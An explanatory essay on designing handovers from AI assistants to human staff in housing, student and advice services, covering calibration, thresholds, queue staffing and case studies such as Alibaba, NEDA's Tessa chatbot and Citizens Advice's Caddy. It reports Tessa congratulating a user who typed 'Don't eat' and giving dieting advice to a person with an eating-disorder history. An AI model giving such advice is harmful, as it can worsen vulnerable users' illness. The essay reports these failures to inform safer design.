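A model's stated confidence is weak evidence on its own. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, cite earlier studies that found it poorly calibrated and very sensitive to how the request is worded. For content moderation, they instead built a predictor, a small separate program that learns from marked examples when the language model tends to be wrong. It combined the probabilities behind the model's output, the model's stated confidence, and two flags the model could raise when the evidence or the policy left it unable to decide.

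On a set of English texts, the combined cost of mistakes and reviews for GPT-4o-mini was $38 with the predictor, compared with $132 with the best single signal. Escalations fell from 331 to 148. The gains were less consistent on videos in 12 languages, and for two of the models the predictor saved little or nothing. It also needed about 800 to 3,500 marked examples for training, more than many landlords will have.

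The flags are worth copying even without the predictor. If the assistant doesn't know who else lives in the flat, it can ask the tenant, but if the landlord's policy doesn't cover lodgers, the tenant can't help and a manager needs to fill the gap.

Bachar and colleagues found that letting a moderation model reason in writing before it answered inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration. This seems to conflict with *Act or Escalate?*, where reasoning helped. The results probably differ because the models in *Act or Escalate?* were given a reliability figure and only had to weigh it against the consequences, while the moderation models had to estimate their own reliability.

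None of these methods can detect a fact that the person hasn't mentioned, such as a court hearing on Thursday.

### Checking calibration on the organisation's own cases

A confidence score is calibrated if answers scored at 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Until someone has checked this, the score can't be treated as the probability that an answer is right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are inexact estimates, which they are in every real assistant. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proved a bound on the extra loss from badly chosen handovers and concluded that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated router. Shaikh identifies "confidently wrong" predictions as the main way such systems fail. Chatbots failed in this way when they underrated psychiatric emergencies with high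 confidence.

To run the check, staff mark a few hundred recent answers right or wrong without seeing their confidence scores. Someone then groups the answers by score. The table shows invented results for 400 answers.

| Confidence score | Answers | Average score | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 0.98 | 184 | 92% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 60 | 0.78 | 45 | 75% |
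| Below 0.70 | 40 | 0.55 | 24 | 60% |

This assistant is overconfident in its higher scores, and the error affects who reaches staff. In the tenant example, p was 0.90. If answers with that score are right only 80% of the time, staff would add 0.17 to the chance of a right answer instead of 0.07, and the assistant should hand over when w reaches £47, not £114. In that case, people with between £47 and £114 at stake have been getting an answer from the assistant when they should have reached a person.

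The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share of answers with that score that staff found to be right. Fanconi and van der Schaar did this more smoothly by fitting a curve to only 100 marked answers. A hundred answers are enough to reveal a large bias but too few to support a high threshold. If 80 of the 100 are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. To be reasonably sure that an error rate is below 1%, staff would have to mark about 300 answers and find no mistakes.

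The sample must include answers that went out without staff involvement. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's design, the system adjusts its thresholds using the cases it passed to a human, because it later receives a correct answer only for those. A service that learned only from handovers would never find out about mistakes the assistant made with high confidence.

An assistant can be well calibrated on average and still give inaccurate confidence estimates for a small group. In *Act or Escalate?*, GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

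A confidence score can be accurate overall but too high for one group of people. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers with a score of 0.95, and 950 are right. Fluent writers receive 960 of the answers, of which 922 are right. People with limited English receive the other 40, of which only 28 (70%) are right. Staff would raise this second group's chance of a right answer by 27 percentage points, so the assistant should hand over their cases even when only £40 is at stake, but no one could see this from the overall figures.

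*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that having a system answer only when its confidence is above a threshold usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The system will appear to work well unless someone checks each group. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) warned that the language models of its time could also distribute reliable information unequally, although it did not measure the effect on real users.

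A random sample of 400 answers might include only 16 to people with limited English, so the organisation should deliberately collect more answers to this group. Until it has enough, it could use a higher threshold for their conversations or offer all of them the option of talking to staff.

### One threshold for each kind of question

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* that having software learn a separate decision for every message, based on dozens of features, can make results worse when data are scarce. They compared three ways to choose between answering, looking up more evidence, passing the question to a larger model and abstaining. The first used the same action for every question, the second sorted questions into a few groups and chose one action per group, and the third decided question by question.

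On a test of logical reasoning with 203 questions, the grouped rule did best, with an average loss of 0.7195 (lower is better). The single fixed action, which makes no distinctions between questions, scored 0.7520, slightly better than the question-by-question rule at 0.7546. The researchers calculated that the question-by-question rule would have needed about 1,898 questions before anyone could be confident that it was an improvement. On two tests about images, the signals separated good answers from bad ones much more clearly, so 23 and 45 questions were enough. Those tests had 920 and 1,145 questions, and the question-by-question rule did best on both. Weaker signals require many more questions, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed.

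These experiments are only loosely comparable to a landlord's list of question types, because software formed the groups and the "expert" was a larger model. But a landlord with 200 marked cases is probably in much the same position as the researchers were with the logic test. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also supports using groups. It found that Chow's single threshold stops being the best choice when probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes of data do better.

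Most organisations can sensibly use one corrected value of p for each combination of question type and confidence band, and raise w when the person has more to lose.

### A support service that automated 45% of sessions

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold used in a live support system at T-Tech, the researchers' company. Human operators there chat with customers and carry out tasks such as credit requests and account checks.

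The team introduced automation in stages, first recording what operators did and training a model to predict the next step. The model then suggested steps, and operators accepted or corrected those that affected the customer. The team used this feedback to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether a proposed step was right. The system now carries out a step that affects the customer on its own only if the critic's score is above a threshold. Otherwise, an operator takes over. The team sets the threshold so that operators would have accepted a target share of the automated steps, for example 90%.

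In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Average operator time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Operators graded the outcomes without knowing which group each came from and found no significant difference in correctness.

Two of the safeguards would suit a housing or student service. The team kept human approval for any type of issue that had too few examples to train a reliable critic. If a type of issue showed warning signs, such as more corrections by operators, automation stopped for that type until the team had retrained and recalibrated the models.

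The headline figure may include people who gave up, because a session counted as automated if the customer stopped replying and a time limit passed. The critic also learned what operators accept, which isn't always what is right. Of the rejections, 37.2% reflected operators' preferences or optional steps rather than clear errors, and if operators habitually overlook something, the critic will learn to overlook it too. Operators accepted 91.7% of the suggested transfers to a colleague but only 50.8% of the suggested messages to customers. Messages are most of what a tenant or student wants from an assistant, so a landlord shouldn't expect to automate 45% of its conversations on this evidence.

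### Whether harm to a person can have a price

A tenants' adviser might reject the whole calculation because nobody knows what losing a home costs in pounds, and a designer who enters a figure has largely made it up. The figure may also reflect the interests of whoever supplies it. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an undetected error from the business their company would lose when customers left, and concluded that a human review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake. At that ratio, under Chow's rule, the model would handle a case whenever it was more than 36% likely to be right, although the best cut-off in their tests was nearer 50%. Counting only its own losses may be reasonable for the company's purposes, but a landlord that priced an eviction by its own lost rent would give almost no value to the tenant's home.

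At a minimum, an organisation should make w measure the harm to the person, so that losing £100 counts as much worse for someone with no savings.

For the gravest harms the adviser is right, and the organisation should use a fixed rule. A fixed rule is also more practical. As w grows, s/w shrinks towards zero, so the decision depends on whether staff are even slightly more likely to be right than the assistant, which a few hundred marked answers can't show.

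A service can set a target error rate instead of pricing wrong answers and handovers, and Franc and colleagues recommend this kind of model where the two costs come in different units. But the resulting threshold still implies a price. If staff are always right and a handover costs £8, a threshold of 0.90 treats a wrong answer as costing £80. The adviser could fairly reply that working with limited staff is not the same as valuing someone's loss at £80. The implied price still helps with finding mistakes. For example, someone should ask why if the service applies that threshold to questions about an £800 deposit.

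It is better to use ranges, which don't have to be in money. Only the ratio of w to s matters, so an organisation can ask experienced staff how many needless handovers they would accept to prevent one wrong answer of a given kind. It should ask tenants or students the same question, since they bear the harm. The table shows how the answers might convert to thresholds if q is 0.97.

| What a wrong answer could lead to | Needless handovers worth accepting to prevent one | Lowest p at which the assistant may answer |
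|---|---|---|
| A wasted trip or a repeated form | 3 to 10 | 0.64 to 0.87 |
| A missed payment or a lost grant | 20 to 60 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Losing a home or being in danger | No figure | None, because a fixed rule applies |

If p is above the range, the assistant answers, and if p is below it, the case goes to staff. If p is within the range, where people disagree about how to value the harm, the assistant can answer and also offer a member of staff. Many disagreements about w won't change the decision. In the tenant example, any loss above £114 leads to a handover, so nobody has to settle whether to value the loss of her deposit at £600 or £900.

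## Making the handover and staffing it

Even if an assistant is right to send a tenant's case to staff on Tuesday, she can still lose her home if nobody opens it before her hearing on Thursday. Until a member of staff takes the case on, the assistant has to tell the person what is happening, pass on the right information and notice if nobody responds. The organisation needs enough staff on duty to respond in time.

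### From the assistant to a named person

The assistant should first tell the person what will happen and why. For the tenant with the hearing, it might write: "Your hearing is on Thursday, so I'd like a housing officer to ring you today. Is that all right? You can keep asking me questions while you wait." The reason comes from her own message, so she doesn't have to wonder what the software has concluded about her. If she says no, the assistant should tell her how to request a call if she changes her mind.

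The assistant then has to agree with her what it will pass on. British banks and debt advisers use a memory aid called TEXAS when a customer discloses something personal. The one-page *TEXAS Framework* (2021), from the UK charity Surviving Economic Abuse, tells bank staff to thank the customer, explain who will see the information, get explicit consent to use it, ask questions and signpost other help. Customers should know exactly what the bank will record, and they shouldn't have to repeat their story unnecessarily.

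UK law doesn't always require explicit consent, although the guide calls it a legal requirement. The law allows other grounds, for example when someone's life is at risk and they can't give consent, so an assistant shouldn't delay an emergency handover to wait for consent.

In ordinary cases, the assistant can show the tenant the summary it plans to send and let her correct or delete lines. She may want the officer to know about the hearing but not about her medication. Even if she deletes nearly everything, "please ring this tenant about a hearing on Thursday" gives the officer enough to start with. The assistant should also ask which number or address is safe to use.

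Staff need a summary because few can read sixty messages before ringing back, but AI summaries can contain serious errors. Social Work Today covered research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. One social worker described a transcription tool whose summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had said nothing of the kind. The article also mentions a study of care records from an English council, in which some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. The institute's Parker (2026) warned in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the consequences could be serious if nobody reviews such output properly. An assistant that works from typed messages avoids mishearing people, but it can still invent or slant information.

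The record should therefore include the person's own words, link each line of the summary to the message it came from, and separate what the person said from what the software inferred. The table shows an invented record for the tenant.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Her own words | "can i spread the 900 over a few months, court is thurs" |
| Deadline | Court hearing on Thursday at 10am |
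| What the assistant told her | How payment plans work, but nothing about the hearing |
| What staff need to do | Ring today about the arrears and the hearing |
| How to contact her | By phone after 2pm, and not by email, which her partner reads |
| Inferred by software, unconfirmed | She may be distressed |

The officer needs to know what the assistant has already told her, because some of it may be wrong and she may be about to act on it.

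Every case also needs an owner. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard way for software to record who is responsible for each piece of work. One participant proposes a handoff, another accepts it, and the log records both events. An organisation can then see the dangerous interval when the assistant has stopped handling a case and nobody has taken it over. The protocol is a draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, and is illustrated with invented cases, so it offers useful designs but no evidence that they work.

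In one of the invented cases, a worker finishing a night shift passes on three support tickets with a note warning that the AI's draft reply to one customer quotes an out-of-date policy. The note is a good idea, but it goes to the whole next shift, so each person can assume that a colleague has the case. A landlord should have one officer accept a tenant's case and should give the tenant that officer's name.

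The assistant should promise contact by a time that the team nearly always meets. If nine out of ten callbacks happen within 40 minutes, "within the hour" is a fair promise, but quoting the average wait would mislead many people. The time limit should also depend on the case. In another example from the CHAP paper, an insurance claimant was in a crash while driving to their mother's funeral, and the system gives a senior handler four hours to pick up the claim. Four hours may be fine for a claim, but it is far too long for someone locked out at ten at night.

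If no officer has accepted the case halfway to the promised time, the software should alert a second named person and then a manager, and the assistant should tell the tenant about the delay before the promised time passes. Shahid and colleagues attach a deadline and a default answer to some of the questions an AI agent asks staff, so somebody has already decided what happens if staff don't reply. For a tenant in arrears, a sensible default is to pause the next enforcement letter rather than close the enquiry.

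The tenant may also miss the officer's call. Many people ignore calls from numbers they don't recognise, so the assistant can tell her which number the officer will call from. After a missed call, the officer should try the other contact method she agreed to and keep the case open.

### People who can't use the phone or the chat

A callback doesn't help a tenant who can't use the phone. The *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, advises designers to check that people can use the human channel before offering it, and to have an accessible alternative ready. It suggests letting staff join the chat, booking a call for working hours, or emailing staff with a copy to the user. Some people can't use any of these. Someone who has trouble speaking and reading after a stroke, for example, may need a home visit, an office appointment or a relative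 who can act for them.

The UK government's *Making the social housing complaints process accessible*, a handbook for landlords in England, recommends asking tenants how they prefer to communicate and noting the answer on their file. It also recommends a procedure for adding a trusted representative to the record, so an officer who can't reach the tenant knows whom else to call. Landlords also need access to independent interpreters because a relative isn't always a safe choice, as when a woman needs to report violence by the partner who would be interpreting for her.

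An assistant can block a handover by asking for information the person can't provide. The handbook says blind tenants may not be able to take accurate photos of a problem, and advises landlords to inspect the home themselves. If an assistant won't pass on a repair until it has a photo, tenants who can't take one never reach staff.

### When someone is in immediate danger

Someone who writes "I'm not safe at home tonight" shouldn't have to approve a summary first. The assistant and staff need a shorter sequence:

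1. The assistant drops the original question and gives the emergency number in its first sentence.
2. It alerts the duty officer with a call or an alarm that someone will hear, and sends the whole conversation along with any address on file.
3. It asks where the person is and whether it is safe to keep typing.
4. It stays in the conversation and gives honest updates until a member of staff joins.
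5. The member of staff gives their name, takes over, and decides whether to call the emergency services.

In step 4, the assistant might write, "I'm an automated assistant. I've alerted our duty officer, who should join this chat within five minutes. If you're in danger now, call 999." It shouldn't go back to discussing the rent, and it shouldn't end the chat because the person has gone quiet. If the officer is late, it should tell the person. If nobody is on duty, it must say so, because someone who believes help is coming may not look for it elsewhere.

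The person also has to be able to use the emergency number. In the UK, deaf people can make a video call to 999 in British Sign Language, and anyone who has registered beforehand can text. A mobile caller who can't safely speak can press 55 when prompted.

Staff who take over can use BLAKE, a protocol for debt advisers. *Vulnerability* (2018), a resource pack from the University of Bristol's Personal Finance Research Centre, sets it out with sample wording. The adviser takes a breath and acknowledges what the client has said, listens, asks questions to fill the gaps, keeps the client safe, and ends by summarising what they have agreed. Advisers should contact the emergency services if a client is harming themselves or about to, can't respond, clearly intends to die or has a plan. They need to find out where the client is, whether anyone else is there, and whether the client has taken drugs,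 alcohol or medication.

The pack recommends asking about suicide directly, and says that doing so won't increase the risk. An assistant could ask, but it would then have to judge how urgent the case is, which chatbots do unreliably. If staff can join within minutes, the assistant should probably leave the question to them. The pack also suggests asking the police for a welfare visit when the danger isn't immediate, but many English forces have cut back on the welfare checks they attend since 2023, so organisations should find out what their local force will do.

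Handing every such case to a specialist has drawbacks. In *Customers who are thinking about suicide*, Fitch (2017) pointed out that specialists may be unavailable. He added that people often disclose suicidal thoughts because they trust a particular person, and that such trust "isn't as easily transferred as a call". Some people may tell an assistant because it isn't a person, and they could feel betrayed when a person appears. Warning them first, as the assistant does in step 4, at least avoids a surprise.

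Fitch suggested that organisations consider giving all frontline staff basic skills in these conversations. A quarter of frontline debt collection staff had spoken in the previous year to at least one customer they seriously believed might kill themselves. A quarter were unsure what to do, and 37% thought they hadn't had enough training. The Money Advice Trust's *Suicide First Aid Training* still puts the share of frontline staff who receive such a disclosure each year at one in four. After such a conversation, someone should contact the customer again, because the debt that contributed to the crisis will still be there. The member of staff will also need a break and a chance to talk, which they won't get if the rota puts the next case on their screen straight away.

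### What happened when staff took over at Alibaba

The best evidence on what staff achieve after a takeover comes from online shopping. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI system on customer service chats at Taobao, its main Chinese marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, reports on 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the system for 17 days, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves.

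The system handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Each supervisor watched these chats while serving other customers and could take over at any time. Two algorithms could also force a takeover, one when the customer wanted something the system couldn't do and the other when it detected frustration or doubt.

Ratings for the chats that the AI could take were 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale than when workers did everything. To find the source of the drop, the researchers sorted 11,069 supervised chats by type of takeover and paired each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

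| What happened | Chats | Length | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover because the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Takeover because the algorithm detected frustration | 954 | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker stepped in before either algorithm | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points, on weak evidence | Down 0.524 |
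| No takeover | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | Down 0.858 |

(The percentages for length are logarithmic. In ordinary terms, the takeovers made chats about 21%, 50% and 10% longer, and chats without one were about 48% shorter.)

When the AI couldn't handle a request, workers restored the chat to the quality of an all-human one, but this took more of the customer's time. They mostly failed to restore that quality once the algorithm had detected frustration. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did better, though their customers were still less happy than those who had dealt with a person throughout.

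The researchers blame reduced effort. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after a takeover for frustration, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They were also slower to reply and less likely to take the initiative (44% compared with 58%), though their empathy scores were about the same. The researchers link this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying when nothing seems to work. These takeovers came late in the chat, when the customer was already angry, and the workers may have decided they couldn't rescue the conversation.

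This explanation is plausible but not proven. The differences in effort are mostly modest, and an AI model scored the content of the messages, although its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a bonus for quality on the chats they handled alone, but according to the paper, pay for the AI's chats depended on volume. That can't explain why workers put less effort into helping frustrated customers in particular, but it would have given them little reason to persist with those customers.

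The comparison between types of takeover is also weaker evidence than the experiment. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but which customers became frustrated was not random. The researchers matched chats on the mood and urgency of the first message, the type of problem, and the customer's and worker's history. They therefore compared customers who started calmly and then got angry with customers who started calmly and may well have stayed calm. Some of the 0.928-point drop probably reflects the anger, and would have appeared whoever handled the chat. Only 17% of all chats got a rating. The system dates from 2024, and its users wanted help with refunds and parcels. A tenant facing eviction has more to lose from a late takeover, but a housing officer who knows the estate may also try harder than a gig worker handling three chats at once.

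It makes sense for the assistant to hand over after a second failed answer rather than wait for the person to get angry. If the person gets angry before the handover, the case should go to a staff member who has time for it.

In the experiment, workers with the AI system got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled alone (up 0.091 points), apparently because they switched away from those customers less often. The researchers think dedicated supervisors might notice trouble earlier, but could lose touch with ordinary problems and become exhausted from constantly dealing with angry people. A small landlord will have the same people supervising the AI and handling their own chats, and should at least limit how many other chats they have open.

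### How many staff the queue needs

Suppose a service makes 10 handovers an hour and each takes a member of staff 15 minutes. That is two and a half hours of work every hour. Three people can keep up with it, but the average wait is about 21 minutes. A fourth person cuts the wait to about three minutes.

These figures come from Erlang C, the standard formula for queues at call centres, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. Let a be the workload, which is the number of cases per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes (here 10 × 0.25 = 2.5), and c the number of staff. The chance that someone has to wait is:

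P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

The average wait is P × handling time / (c − a). With three staff, B is 15.6 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 6.6, so P is 15.6 / (15.6 + 6.6), or 0.70. The average wait is then 0.70 × 15 / 0.5, or 21 minutes.

| Staff | Share of time busy | Average wait | People who wait more than three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
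| 3 | 83% | 21 minutes | 64% |
| 4 | 63% | 3 minutes | 24% |
| 5 | 50% | 47 seconds | 8% |
| 6 | 42% | 12 seconds | 2% |

Tenants have to wait because they don't arrive at even intervals. Three staff can deal with 12 cases an hour, which leaves very little spare capacity to clear the backlog when five tenants turn up at once. On a strict reading of Spain's new rule that 95% of people who ask for a person should get one within three minutes, this service would need six staff, who would be busy less than half the time. Short waits require that spare time, which staff can spend on work they can drop at once, such as checking old answers.

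Small changes have large effects on waiting times when a team is nearly full. If the assistant sends one more case an hour, the average wait for three staff rises from 21 minutes to 51, so a few needless handovers can delay everyone who has a serious problem. At 12 cases an hour, the queue grows without limit. If a good summary shortens each case from 15 minutes to 12, the average wait falls to about five minutes. Nobody can set the assistant's thresholds sensibly without knowing how many people will be on duty, because that affects how much each handover lengthens the wait.

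Erlang C assumes that people arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate, and that nobody gives up waiting. It assumes that case lengths vary in a particular way, with many short cases and a few very long ones. It also assumes that staff deal with one case at a time, in order of arrival, and that any of them can take any case.

Real services break most of these assumptions. Calls bunch together on Monday mornings and after a batch of rent letters, so a landlord should calculate each part of the day separately. Staff may also handle several chats at once, as at Alibaba, where workers had about three open. If only one officer speaks Polish or handles evictions, the tenants who need that help all wait for one person. The real queue is shorter than the formula predicts because some people give up, but they may be the ones who were too ill to wait. The staff number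 must count only people who are answering, so a team of four with one person at lunch counts as three. The formula is good enough to show that a plan won't work, but a service should check its predictions against the waits it records.

Priority queues help the people most likely to be harmed by waiting. If two of the 10 cases each hour are urgent and go to the front, three staff will reach them in about four minutes on average, and everyone else in about 25. The total amount of waiting stays the same, so the benefit shrinks as more cases count as urgent. If eight out of 10 are marked urgent, those eight wait about 11 minutes and the other two wait over an hour. The software can keep people at the back from waiting indefinitely by moving a case forward as its promised time approaches.

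Four minutes is still too long for someone in immediate danger. The delay comes from waiting for an officer to finish with somebody else, so the organisation needs someone who can stop their own work to respond.

### Nights and weekends

Keeping one person on duty all week takes 168 hours, which is more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. Most small landlords and colleges will have someone on call instead, or share a service with their neighbours. Sharing is efficient as long as there are few cases. If each case takes 15 minutes, the average wait for a single officer is five minutes when one case arrives an hour, but 45 minutes when three do.

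An assistant can reduce staff's workload by sorting calls. *AI phone system handles tenant repairs for housing providers* (Loc, 2026) describes Ring Verity, an automated phone line for repairs outside office hours that a British company launched in November 2026. The line tells callers who smell gas to ring the gas emergency number. For leaks, heating failures and broken door locks, it asks whether anyone in the home is elderly, disabled, very young or unwell before it books an on-call worker. It leaves dripping taps until working hours. The company says the line answers every call immediately and passes reports to the on-call team within seconds.

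All of this is the vendor's own account, and it includes no results. Passing on a report within seconds does not complete the handover, because the on-call plumber may be asleep while water is still coming through the tenant's ceiling. The landlord should therefore measure the time until a person accepts the job. The questions about vulnerability would miss a healthy 30-year-old woman whose former partner has kicked the door in, unless the line also asked whether anyone feels unsafe.

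When nobody is on call for a type of case, the assistant should say when staff will be back and book a time for them to contact the person. It should also name a service that is open now and could help, such as the council's emergency homelessness line. The case should be assigned to a staff member by the time the office opens, so that someone who wrote on Friday night doesn't have to wait behind people who rang at nine on Monday.

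### A charity that closed its helpline

An organisation with an overloaded queue can be tempted to stop offering human support altogether. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year. Five or six paid staff and a changing group of 90 to 165 volunteers ran it. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take six to 11 days.

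On 31 March 2023, four days after staff formally notified NEDA that they had voted to unionise, the charity told them it would close the helpline. It denied that the closure was connected with the union, and said that volunteers without crisis training couldn't take responsibility for such cases. An email to volunteers said that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline closed in May.

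Psychologists had designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a course on body image using a limited set of prewritten replies. A small study found that college students who used it worried less about their weight and shape for up to six months. It was never a substitute for a helpline, and it had known faults. In another study, a user who was asked to set a healthy eating goal typed "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them.

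Later that May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reported that the chatbot suggested she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can feed an eating disorder, though it might sound harmless to most people. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

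Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added a feature the year before that let Tessa write new answers. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. Another eating disorder charity had complained in October 2022 about Tessa's advice on "healthy" snacks. Cass removed that wording but said it came from the prewritten replies, so the generative feature wasn't the only source of problems.

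News reports, including CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, described Tessa as a replacement for the helpline's workers. NEDA's chief executive said in June that the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot were separate and that people had confused them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the March email. Either way, a user who got harmful advice in late May could no longer turn to NEDA's own staff. None of the reports traced an injury to the advice, but people may never tell anyone that a chatbot made them more ill.

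Closing the helpline did nothing for the people in the queue, though NEDA was right that an 11-day wait was unacceptable. One volunteer asked why the charity couldn't have both a chatbot, available day and night to screen people and direct those in crisis to a hotline, and a helpline for those who wanted to talk. That would still have required more staff, or a narrower service that sent crisis calls elsewhere.

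The National Alliance for Eating Disorders took over NEDA's old phone number. Licensed therapists answer the charity's helpline, and by November 2023 its calls had risen 75% in a year, according to the charity's *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023). Not all the callers had previously used NEDA's helpline, since social media companies had also begun sending people to the charity. It hired more therapists and extended its hours.

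## When staff check the AI's answers before they are sent

In draft review, staff check every answer, so the assistant doesn't have to pick out which people to hand over to them. This appeals to advice charities because so many of their clients are already ill, in debt or facing eviction. But it takes staff time on every question, and it works only if the person checking can tell a good draft from a bad one.

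### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice is a network of about 270 local organisations in England and Wales that help people with debt, benefits, energy bills and other problems. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* traces the network's AI tool, Caddy, to a shortage of experienced supervisors. Trainee advisers who got stuck would message a supervisor, and clients waited while the questions piled up.

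The group covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built a prototype in about four weeks. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) then helped develop it for wider use. An answer goes through five steps:

1. A client explains a problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy.
3. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
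4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and approves or rejects it.
5. The adviser receives the approved answer and explains it to the client.

If the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. This is a sensible precaution, since a wrong answer can be hard to disregard once read.

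The supervisor knows the rules better, but the adviser has heard the client. If the client mentions a court hearing on Thursday and the adviser doesn't include it in the question to Caddy, neither Caddy nor the supervisor can take it into account. The adviser can still consider it when replying, which is a big advantage over a system that sends approved text straight to the client.

When Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice presented Caddy to Scottish charities, someone asked whether the supervisor's check was unnecessary and whether the money would be better spent on training. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) records the reply that the supervisor was "a crucial safeguard", especially where accuracy matters most. The check also serves a regulatory purpose by keeping immigration advice under a supervisor who works within the organisation's accreditation.

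### What an approval rate leaves out

*Caddy*, a summary from DSIT and its partners, reports initial results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's drafts without revision, and advisers received checked answers in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to report resolving the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls and that advisers themselves reported whether issues were resolved. An adviser can't know at the end of a call, for example, whether a council will accept the client's appeal.

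i.AI does not appear to have published a full evaluation. The summaries leave out how many advisers were in each group, how i.AI assigned them, and the percentages behind "twice as likely", which could be 10% and 20% or 45% and 90%. The government's own *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to be clear about risks and unintended consequences. For a tool like Caddy, the obvious risk is that supervisors approve wrong answers, and the published results don't include a count of those.

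The approval rate can't replace that count, because a supervisor who approved every draft without reading it would have a rate of 100%. Two offices with the same rate can also miss different numbers of wrong drafts. Suppose Caddy drafts 1,000 answers in each of two offices, and 850 are right. In the first office, supervisors catch 100 of the 150 wrong drafts and edit 100 right ones for wording. In the second, they catch 50 wrong drafts and edit 150 right ones. Both offices approve 800 drafts unchanged, a rate of 80%, but 50 of those are wrong in the first office and 100 in the second.

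Even so, Stanford Law School's account treats approval as correctness and says that Caddy answered correctly eight times out of ten. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests using supervisors' checks to measure quality, but it also points out a drawback of human benchmarks. If a person's work counts as 100% by definition, no tool can do better. It also follows that any mistake the supervisor shares with the tool will count as a success.

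Approval rates also depend on what happens to the draft next. Hospitals have tried AI drafts for replies to patients' messages, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Those replies go straight to the patient, whereas a Caddy supervisor can approve clumsy wording because the adviser will rephrase it. The 80% approval rate may therefore reflect the adviser's role as much as the quality of the drafts.

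Staff approval would be more informative if staff checked answers against a written standard. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, is testing AI drafts of letters that confirm the advice a client has received. According to Money Advice Trust's *CoA AI presentation* (2026), the project's materials included a "gold standard" letter, the financial regulator's guidelines and sector quality standards. Twenty advisers assessed 191 letters in the first pilot and 370 in the second, answering four questions about each letter and rating it red, amber or green. The charity learns much more about what is wrong with a letter from these answers and the rating than it would from a thumbs-down.

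Some advisers wanted to approve Caddy's low-risk answers themselves, and the team planned to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers for use without a supervisor, perhaps eventually in a chatbot for clients. A supervisor's approval shouldn't be enough to add an answer to the bank, because nobody will be there later to catch an error the supervisor missed. Before dropping the check, the team would need specialists to mark a sample of approved answers against the law. Each answer would also need an expiry date, because benefit rules change every year.

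### The Los Angeles experiment

The best evidence on whether staff can spot a bad suggestion comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles charities who help people claim food assistance. Each caseworker got 45 multiple-choice questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). The questions were hard because they reflected mistakes that government offices commonly make. Specialists who audit SNAP cases checked the answers.

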